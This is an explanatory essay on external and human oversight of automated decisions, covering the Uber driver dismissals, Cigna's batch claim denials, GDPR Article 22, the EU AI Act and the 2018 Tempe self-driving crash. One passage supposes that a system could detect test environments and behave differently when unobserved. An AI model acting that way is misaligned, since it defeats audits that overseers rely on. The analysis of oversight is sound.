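# External liaisons as a check on AI decisions, and what they can verify

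## What an external liaison is and what it can be asked to confirm

An external liaison is a named person or small team, from outside the organisation that builds or runs an artificial intelligence (AI) system, whose job is to check the system's decisions or the evidence about them. The phrase describes a role rather than an established legal office, such as "statutory auditor" or "data protection officer" in European law, and most people who do this work go by another title. CSIRO's *Independent Oversight*, a guidance page from Australia's national science agency, describes an external group that reviews whether the development and use of an AI system comply with laws, regulations or standards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, assesses AI models before their developers release them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to test leading AI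 companies' safety claims against non-public information.

External liaisons are in demand because AI systems now help decide who gets a welfare benefit, a loan or a job interview, and the people affected usually cannot see how. The organisation can offer its own assurance, but then it is assessing its own work. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report series from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, lists three possible uses for outside assessments: confirming safety claims, adding independence of method, and supplementing the company's expertise. The third is closer to consultancy than to checking, and one contract can easily cover both.

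### Four questions that sort the role

External liaisons with the same title may do very different work, so it helps to ask what each one checks, when they check it, what power they have, and who appoints and pays them.

An external liaison may check one refusal letter, the system that produces thousands of such letters, or the organisation that bought the system and decides how to test it. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. They focus on AI companies, where a model can do harm inside the company without ever reaching the public, so a test of the public product would miss that harm.

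*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes live monitoring, periodic review after the fact, and limits set in advance. Monitoring is live if the reviewer can still stop a decision from taking effect, even if some time has passed since it was made. If an agency holds a day's refusal letters overnight until somebody has read them, the reader can still stop a letter from going out, and Baum and Laux count that as live. Someone who reads the same letters a week after they were posted can only influence future ones.

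An external liaison's powers can range from approving decisions (nothing happens without the liaison's consent) to stopping them, reporting and publishing. A liaison may also have none of these powers. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, it set up an External Advisory Group that had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data.

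Outsiders' financial ties to the developer are another concern. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers typically give outsiders access to non-public material through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They propose remedies from older kinds of audit: disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor. The same concern applies to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff.

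### In, on and over the loop

Most writing on the subject classifies people by their position relative to a "loop". A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system run and can step in. A human over the loop sets the objectives and reviews aggregate performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a weakness in each position: approval becomes rubber-stamping as volume grows, people monitoring the system become less vigilant, and people reviewing aggregate performance learn late about harm to individuals. It recommends layering the three according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions that involve high values or vulnerable people.

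Baum and Laux replace the loose spatial picture with a causal test of whether the decision would take effect if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop; if it would, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. An older scale of automation puts these arrangements on adjacent levels, one where the computer acts if the human approves and one where it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. The two look almost alike until the reviewer falls behind, when unread cases pile up at a gate but go through at a switch.

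Baum and Laux deny that a gate protects people better than a monitor does. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them is in the loop but oversees nothing, whereas an attentive monitor with a working veto may catch a good deal. Legal tests of meaningful review depend on much the same point. An outsider could in principle hold any of these positions, though few organisations would let daily business wait for an outsider's approval. Baum and Laux see a particular use for an independent overseer where the frontline worker both runs the process and watches over it, because somebody at a higher layer can supply the distance that the worker has lost.

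*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues for dropping the term "loop" altogether for systems that make decisions. The title is modelled on "greenwashing", and the paper objects that "human in the loop" reassures people while hiding what the human does. The phrase mixes two ideas. Keeping a colleague in the loop means sending them information, normally without expecting them to act. In an engineer's control loop, sensor readings go to a controller and instructions go back to the machine, so a person inside the loop can change what happens next. A benefits system has no such return path, and its "human in the loop" might be anyone from an official with a veto to someone copied in on emails. One job description can now combine three duties, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to separate lineages of the term: preventing harm in aviation, authorising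 consequential acts in autonomous weapons, and giving feedback that trains the model in machine learning.

The phrase has effects of its own. Johann Laux, speaking on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, pointed to studies in which people trusted an AI system more once they heard that a human was in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. Wilson and colleagues add that there is a legal incentive to include a human, even a nominal one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, attaches some rights only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so including a human can take a system outside them. Adding a person also doesn't reliably improve the result. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two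 alone, with the losses in decision tasks.

The criticism applies more to the bare phrase than to a careful definition. With their gate and switch, Baum and Laux specify what happens when the human stays silent, but not whether the human knows enough to speak up, a limit they acknowledge. Wilson and colleagues offer better guidance on that point by asking whether the person is helping to train the system or reviewing its live decisions, what effect the person is supposed to have, and what evidence there is of that effect.

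### Verifying and attesting

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide claims for housing benefit, and the system refuses a woman's claim. The city sends the case to an external liaison with the system's own summary, which lists her monthly income as €1,620 and the limit as €1,500. The liaison reads the summary, confirms that 1,620 is more than 1,500, and signs.

The liaison has attested to the refusal, meaning they have vouched for it on the word of the party they are supposed to check. To verify it, they would have to establish the claimant's income from evidence that the city and its system do not control, such as payslips from her employer or a figure direct from the tax office. The €1,620 might include a one-off payment of arrears, which the rules exclude, and the summary would not show this. Baum and Laux devised a test for a different purpose that also fits this case, which is whether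 the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgment by independent means. A liaison who has only the summary does not meet that test.

Attesting has some value because it puts a name on the file, which gives the claimant someone to question. But if the summary is wrong, the attestation is wrong too, and the city hasn't gained an independent second opinion.

In practice there is no sharp line between the two. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the best existing practice was at the lowest level and that the top two were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. By that account, even a very good outside check still included a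 fair amount of attestation.

### Five claims that need separate evidence

Let the liaison in the housing case now go beyond the summary. "The refusal checks out" could still mean any of five things.

1. The decision is right. The claimant's income really was over the limit, and the limit really applied to her. The liaison can establish this by working the case afresh from the payslips and the rules.

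2. The record is true. According to the log, the system fetched the claimant's current tax data and compared it with the limit. A correct refusal does not establish that this happened. The system might have used last year's figure, which happened to fall on the same side of the line. To find out, the liaison needs a trace that somebody else holds, such as the tax office's own list of the queries it received.

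3. The stated reasons are the operative ones. An accurate log of what went in and what came out leaves open which of the inputs made the difference. The summary cites income, but the model may have given weight to her postcode. One test is to run the case again with the income lowered to €1,400 and everything else unchanged. If the system still refuses, then something besides income was enough to sink the claim. This takes access to the system as well as to the file. A plausible explanation is no substitute, and can do damage: the EDPS describes a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, who chose less accurately when a wrong machine recommendation came with a simple, easily read explanation.

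4. Errors are rare across all decisions. One refusal, however thoroughly the liaison examines it, is one refusal. A claim about the whole caseload needs a sample, and the liaison, not the city, should draw it. The EDPS adds that a sample can miss errors that fall mainly on one small group, and that people whose cases nobody picks may get no remedy.

5. The system behaves the same when unobserved. The sample may come from a fortnight when the whole office knew about the audit, or from a test environment in which the software could tell test files from live ones. A low error rate there need not hold elsewhere. Concealment isn't even necessary for the result to mislead. Brundage and colleagues note that developers change models and the software around them so often that an accurate audit finding can go stale within days or weeks.

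Evidence about the system or its logs also doesn't show that a particular decision was correct. A system that errs in one case out of a hundred may have erred in this one, and an accurate log can record a misapplied rule. Organisations that announce an outside check seldom specify which of the five the outsider confirmed, and the easiest to confirm is rarely the one the public has in mind.

### Six conditions, and the four of Sterz and colleagues

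To establish any of these claims, the liaison needs independence, meaning no stake in the answer, and access to the evidence itself, including evidence that the checked party did not select. The liaison also needs competence in both the subject (housing law, in the example) and the system, and enough time for the case at hand. Finally, the liaison needs the authority to change the decision when they find an error, and the freedom to tell people outside the organisation what the check found. If these are too limited for the review to have changed the outcome, it is a symbolic check.

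The best-known list of this kind is in Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and lists four things a person needs to achieve it: causal power (the person can make a relevant difference), epistemic access (the person knows enough about the situation and the available actions), self-control (the person can decide on an action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (the person wants to do the job properly). The paper treats effectiveness as a matter of degree and uses "effective" to mean effective enough in the context.

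Authority to change the outcome is close to what they call causal power. They exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a right to object in an office that ignores objections by default. The EDPS gives an example from Poland, where advisers in job centres could formally override an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

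Access, competence and time all contribute to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. They deliberately leave competence off their list because being competent means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other entries already cover. They say time pressure erodes knowledge and, in extreme cases, power. For an outside appointment, it is still practical to list competence and time separately, because whoever makes the appointment can check a candidate's qualifications and contracted hours before the work starts but cannot check epistemic access that way.

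Independence and fitting intentions are related but different. Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfairness, two duties that may conflict. Such divided loyalty undermines fitting intentions. But a conscientious liaison paid by the city can have fitting intentions without being independent, and a liaison with no ties to anyone may lack fitting intentions because they don't care.

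None of the six conditions covers self-control, which includes the capacity to stay attentive through dull work, so an appointee can meet all six and still be too tired to read the files. The four conditions from Sterz and colleagues leave out freedom to report because they have in mind a person who can act on the system or its effects, whereas an outsider may only be able to speak out. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review Ofqual's algorithm, it was met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, according to the EDPS.

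Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the conditions of moral responsibility. On their account, a liaison who lacks the power to change a decision, or the knowledge to judge it, is not responsible for it, even if they signed off on it. Institutions may blame the liaison anyway. Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that buckles to protect the passengers. An experiment offers some support for linking power and knowledge. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash and also felt less knowledgeable. This leaves open whether they actually knew less.

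## Symbolic human review at Uber and Cigna

Between 2018 and 2020, Uber closed the accounts of four drivers in Britain and Portugal, accusing them of fraud and telling them the decision was final. *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, by the Dutch lawyer van Helden (2021), reports that Uber accused some of posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, and others of manipulating the app to see which rides paid best before accepting one. The drivers went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European base, and argued that software had dismissed them.

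Uber replied that people had made the decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software with dozens of rules picked out suspicious activity and passed it to Uber's operational risk team. Under internal protocols, the team had to look at other facts before confirming or ruling out fraud, and two members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation. Van Helden reports that the court found there had been "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim.

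On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but the court found that Uber had not shown this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". That translation comes from TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, a trade-press report that relies on the drivers' account. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had or how they influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, adds that the court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team had spoken to after a temporary block and before a final decision.

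The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which made human intervention plausible enough for the court. The interview is weak evidence, since an interviewer can listen to a driver and then confirm whatever the software flagged. But it at least showed that a person had done something the software hadn't, and Uber produced no such evidence for the other three drivers.

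Both courts heard much the same description of the Kraków team. The District Court accepted Uber's attestation, while the Court of Appeal asked for evidence to verify it. The appeal ruling therefore establishes only that Uber failed to prove careful review, and the reviewers may still have read every file with care. The finding also concerned how Uber reached its decisions and left open whether the drivers had cheated.

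### What the drivers won

Once the decisions counted as solely automated, Uber owed the drivers an explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("explain it to me one more time"), a Dutch legal commentary, sets out what the court wanted in it: the factors behind the decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons. Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court held that withholding everything was disproportionate, Fountain Court Chambers (2023) report, given the effect of an unexplained dismissal. (Their barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer.)

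Metikoš welcomes this but objects that the Dutch court tied the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. A company that can prove genuine human review therefore owes the driver less of an explanation, even if an algorithm largely determined the decision. The driver may then learn less about the software than if the review had failed to satisfy the court. Austria's data protection authority had taken a wider view of the right in 2020.

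In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not given two drivers the explanation it had been ordered to provide, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the drivers' union ADCU. Uber had supplied more detail about its human review but nothing meaningful about the automated part. The penalty was €4,000 a day with no upper limit, and by then it had run for 146 days. Personnel Today reported that Uber maintained it was protecting trade secrets and that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

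In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, of €824,990,000. The French regulator, CNIL, had received the original complaint. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) says Uber was fined for temporarily blocking drivers suspected of fraud, and for temporarily or permanently deactivating drivers with low customer ratings, all with a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine did not cover permanent dismissals for fraud, which were the Kraków team's job, so it adds no evidence about what that team did. Uber disputes the findings. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, it said that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, and that it would appeal.

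Some decisions may have no human reviewer at all. In 2026 a Dutch foundation summoned Uber to court over pay and the allocation of rides. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from that summons, alleges that Uber's system decides both without human intervention. No court has yet tested the allegation in that case, but in 2023 the Court of Appeal found that Uber's pricing affects drivers considerably because it applies to every passenger they carry. Nobody could approve each fare by hand while the passenger waits, so a check on fares would have to examine the pricing system as a whole.

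### Cigna's doctors

The reviewers at Cigna, a large American health insurer, were licensed doctors with the authority to approve or refuse a claim, which answers two of the questions that Uber left open. In March 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica with The Capitol Forum. They described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compared the code for a test or treatment with the diagnosis on the claim and flagged any pair that was not on Cigna's list of acceptable pairs. A doctor then signed off the refusals in batches, without opening the patients' records.

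Internal company documents showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to do fifty cases. A few cases may have been read properly, but with an average this low there can't have been many.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that used no artificial intelligence and was meant to speed up payment for routine, mostly inexpensive procedures. It also said that the review came after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it, and that patients could appeal.

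The reply is partly fair, since refusing to pay for a blood test is less serious than refusing to authorise surgery, and a lookup table is very different from a language model. But it also weakens the case for having a doctor sign, because a doctor adds nothing to a computer's check of whether two codes match. "Medically necessary" normally means that this patient needed this test. To judge that, someone has to look at the patient's history, and 1.2 seconds isn't long enough to open it.

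Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue, including the argument that Cigna had broken the terms of health plans that reserved decisions on medical necessity for a medical director. In that ruling, the judge assumed the patients' allegations were true and made no finding about what any doctor had done.

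State legislatures moved faster. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has required a licensed physician or another competent health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. Any algorithm an insurer uses must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely on group data alone. Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgment and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. The Arizona law seems to prohibit almost exactly what Cigna did with PxDx.

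Neither statute sets a minimum time per case, though, so a regulator who suspects batch signing would need the insurer's logs to show it. States also generally cannot apply their insurance laws to health plans that employers fund themselves, and those plans cover most Americans insured through work.

### When a human counts in law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a specific law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

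Under guidelines that the European data protection regulators finalised in February 2018, a company cannot avoid the rule by adding a nominal human reviewer. Metikoš summarises them as requiring human involvement that is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Leiden law professor Zwenne (2022) quotes another passage, on systems that only produce a recommendation. If a person reviews the recommendation and takes other factors into account in the final decision, the decision is not solely automated.

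This test covers two of the six conditions for an effective liaison, authority and competence. It also partly covers access, because a reviewer can't weigh other factors without seeing them. It doesn't mention time, although a reviewer who has none can't weigh those factors and will fail the test anyway. It omits independence and freedom to report. A company's own employee can satisfy the test, and Article 22 doesn't require that employee to tell anyone outside the company what the reviews found.

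The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the reach of Article 22 in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny making any decision, while the bank that made it could not explain the score.

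Under SCHUFA, having an official make the final decision no longer settles whether that decision is automated. It depends on how strongly the official relies on the machine's output. The court did not define "strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. This suggests that a liaison could measure how often reviewers depart from the system's recommendations. A very low rate can mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking it, and only reworking a sample of cases would show which.

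In February 2025 the same court ruled on trade secrets in a case about the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's. An outsider sees the material even if the person affected does not, so companies can no longer rely on secrecy as a complete defence, as Uber tried to do.

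Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rule on solely automated decisions. It generally permits them if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. The Act still defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act does not itself list the qualities of a good reviewer.

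Organisations can look to the guidance on AI and data protection from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, which predates the Act. The regulator expects reviewers to take an active part, weigh the recommendation alongside other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. It also warns that a reviewer may defer to the system out of habit, or because the system is too opaque to question. A Cigna-style batch signature would be hard to defend under that guidance. But in Britain an organisation that fails the test now usually has to provide safeguards, whereas under the EU rule its decision may be unlawful from the start.

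### The overseer in the EU AI Act

The GDPR test looks backwards, at whether a human was really involved in a decision about a particular person. The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the design side. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used for hiring, for dismissing workers or allocating their tasks, for credit scoring and for public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14(4), whoever has that job must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

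- **(a) Understand and monitor.** The overseer should understand the system's relevant capacities and limits well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions. For the Kraków team this would have meant knowing, for instance, which fraud rules tend to misfire.
- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias**, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other available evidence. Awareness is a modest demand, because someone can know all about the bias and still give in to it at the end of a long shift.
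- **(c) Interpret the output correctly**, with whatever tools are available. A flag marked "fraud" might mean a confirmed pattern or a mild statistical oddity, and the reviewer needs to know which.
- **(d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** This is the nearest item to authority over an individual case.
- **(e) Intervene or stop the system**, with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. This suits a machine in motion better than a queue of letters, where a halt leaves people waiting for a decision they need.

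Article 14(4) lists five things an overseer must be able to do. A provider could enable all five for a reviewer who never overrides anything, so records showing that a company complied are not evidence that its overseers caught any errors.

Article 14(5) goes further for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition on a crowd. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, and these areas include some of the situations where a false match would do the most harm. Uber's procedure also required two people to agree, and the Court of Appeal was not persuaded by it. A second reviewer who sees the same alert and knows that a colleague has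 already approved it may add little, a problem that researchers have tested with pairs of human monitors. It is therefore important that the two verifications are separate, but the Act's preamble suggests that automatic logs could be enough to document them. Such logs would record when each person clicked, but not whether each had made their own judgment.

Under Article 26(2), the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The article doesn't require these people to be employees, so a city could appoint an outside liaison if it also gave that person real power over the case. The preamble expressly allows the two people who verify a biometric match to come from different organisations. But the article doesn't require overseers to be independent either, so a deployer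 can comply by choosing someone whose bonus depends on how many files they clear.

These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Even then, they might not apply to Cigna's system if an insurer used it in Europe. The Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but doesn't mention private claims handling, and a fixed table of codes may not count as AI. Article 22 of the GDPR has neither limit, because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

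### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Ben Green thinks that rules like these can do harm even when organisations follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found three approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others stress officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm. A third group requires human input to be "meaningful", usually through training or explanations of the output.

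His first objection draws on experiments, which suggest that people who work with algorithms are poor at telling good advice from bad, and that explanations and training don't reliably fix this. His second is that if oversight mostly fails, a rule that allows a risky algorithm on condition that a human oversees it will allow the algorithm with very little protection. Agencies can then adopt tools they could not otherwise justify, and the public has a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the clerk becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame while the people who chose the tool escape it.

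Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The justification would then go to public, democratic review, and the agency could not proceed without approval. If the evidence showed that human reviewers could not catch the system's errors, the agency could no longer cite human review as a reason to adopt it.

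The 2021 Uber ruling fits Green's worry fairly well, since a description of human review was enough to take the drivers outside Article 22. But the drivers could appeal, and won in 2023, because the law already had a standard for human involvement that Uber could fail. They needed a union, a specialist lawyer and several years, so the standard protected people who could get to court and probably not many others. Green also wrote about governments, and it isn't obvious who would hold the democratic vote on an insurer's claims software. A state insurance regulator is perhaps the closest equivalent.

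Johann Laux, one of the two scholars behind the gate-and-switch test, accepts much of the evidence but draws a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he agrees that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He argues that democracies have always had to give power to fallible people, and that they cope by building distrust into their institutions. Officials serve limited terms, give reasons for their decisions, decide important matters collectively and answer to courts. Laux proposes similar principles for human oversight of AI, so that institutions are prepared for an overseer's failure and can correct it.

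Green and Laux agree more than they seem to. Both want institutions to do the work that individual reviewers can't, but Green concentrates on the decision to adopt the system, while Laux spends more effort on what happens once someone has the job of reviewing. Laux's proposal depends on how well the reviewers are overseen, so Green's demand for evidence applies to the people overseeing them too. A manager who audits the Kraków team by counting completed reviews would find nothing wrong, and an insurer could run a committee over its batch-signing doctors that meets every month and never opens a medical record.

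### An outsider in the same seat

The reviewers at Uber and Cigna were insiders, but using outsiders instead would not necessarily have improved the reviews. An outside doctor using Cigna's PxDx system would have had no career at the company to protect, but would have seen the same codes without a patient record and had the same queue to clear. Even the doctor's independence would have been doubtful if Cigna paid per batch and could choose another contractor the next year. At Uber's Kraków office, an outsider might have done worse than the staff because they would have known less about how drivers actually cheat.

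Outsiders got involved in both cases, with mixed results. ProPublica reported on Nick van Terheyden, a doctor himself, after Cigna refused to pay for his vitamin D test. He appealed inside the company and lost. Seven months after the test, an outside physician read his medical records and concluded that the test was justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The reviewer was independent, had the records and enough time to read them, and worked under a procedure that gave the conclusion effect. But the review helped one patient, and an external review that begins with an appeal doesn't reach people who never appeal. A Cigna document had estimated that only about 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

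In a separate case from 2021, Transport for London, the city's transport regulator, had both independence and power. According to ADCU's *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate 'robo-fired' drivers*, Uber routinely notified the regulator that it had dismissed a driver, and the regulator revoked his licence. A magistrates' court later ordered the regulator to return it. By the union's account, an outside body turned a company's unproven accusation into an official sanction. The driver was worse off than if the regulator had never been told, because a second institution now appeared to confirm Uber's accusation.

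An outsider doing the same job could have made a large difference in one way, by reporting the problem. ProPublica learned about the ten-second batches from people who had left Cigna, and an employee who goes to the press or a regulator puts their job at risk. A liaison with a contractual right to report could have disclosed in the first week how many files they had to sign and how fast, without reading any medical records. That right would have to be in the contract from the start, because a company with something to hide is unlikely to grant it later.

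Appointing an outside liaison also creates a legal risk for the people it is meant to protect. The test under Article 22 is whether a human was meaningfully involved, and a respected external name on each dismissal would help a company argue that one was. If a court accepted that argument because of the name alone, drivers could lose the right to an explanation that the Court of Appeal gave them. A liaison would be wise to keep the kind of evidence that Uber could not produce: what they looked at in each case besides the alert, whom they spoke to, and how often they rejected a dismissal.

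## The Tempe crash and the limits of a single human monitor

Around the time Uber's reviewers in Kraków began confirming dismissals, another part of the company was relying on human monitors to stop its experimental self-driving cars from hurting anyone. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The monitor in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed Uber's three-week training programme, had a clear view of the road and could take over at any moment by braking or steering. She appeared to have the competence, access and authority that an overseer needs.

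The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is an independent American agency that investigates the causes of accidents and leaves legal blame to the courts.

### The last six seconds

The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software, was on its second lap of a test route. The table shows the software's log alongside the video from a camera facing Vasquez.

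| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle"; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
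| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle, directly in the car's path; begins a one-second pause | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez steers | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

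The radar detected Herzberg early enough. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not track her steady walk towards the car's lane. Uber's engineers had also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators they routinely met such people.

Uber built in the one-second pause because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When a hazard seemed to call for hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't warn the operator that the pause had begun. If the strongest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. Vasquez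 was what Baum and Laux call a switch, because the car carried on if she did nothing. The first signal that she needed to act came a fifth of a second before the impact.

The NTSB analysed the operator's gaze over 31.5 minutes of driving on public roads and found that she spent 34% of that time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. According to a video service's records, her account was streaming a television programme throughout.

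Accounts of what she was looking at still conflict. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators log events, but its records show no activity at the time. Her lawyers later said that she was reading Uber's staff messaging app on a work phone on her knee, while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, although it was outside the camera's view.

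On either account, she wasn't watching the road. Drivers coming out of a bend don't usually scan the far side of the road, but even allowing for this, the investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

### How Uber came to depend on one person

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, ready to take over, and the other noted anything unusual on a laptop in the passenger seat. In September and October, Uber merged the two jobs. It had installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking, and with one person per car it could run more cars. Vasquez had started training for the passenger-seat job, and Uber switched her to working alone on 25 October.

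The NTSB thought the change made the task harder in two ways. The operator, now alone, occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. She had also lost a colleague who might have spotted the hazard and whose presence would have reminded her to pay attention. That colleague would presumably have noticed her looking at a phone for 26 seconds.

Uber had removed another safeguard. The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfectly working sensors, which makes the result look better, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain,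 using a dummy pushing a bicycle, also found that a standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

Each of these decisions looks tolerable if the other safeguards work. Uber could suppress emergency braking because an operator could step in, and it could manage with one operator because the tablet had made the job easier. Nobody seems to have asked how much the arrangement depended on one person's attention. Uber had no safety division at the time, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

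Uber forbade operators to use their phones. A poster in the garage showed a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait", according to True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*. The company had video of every operator at work, but supervisors rarely watched it unless somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and they retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

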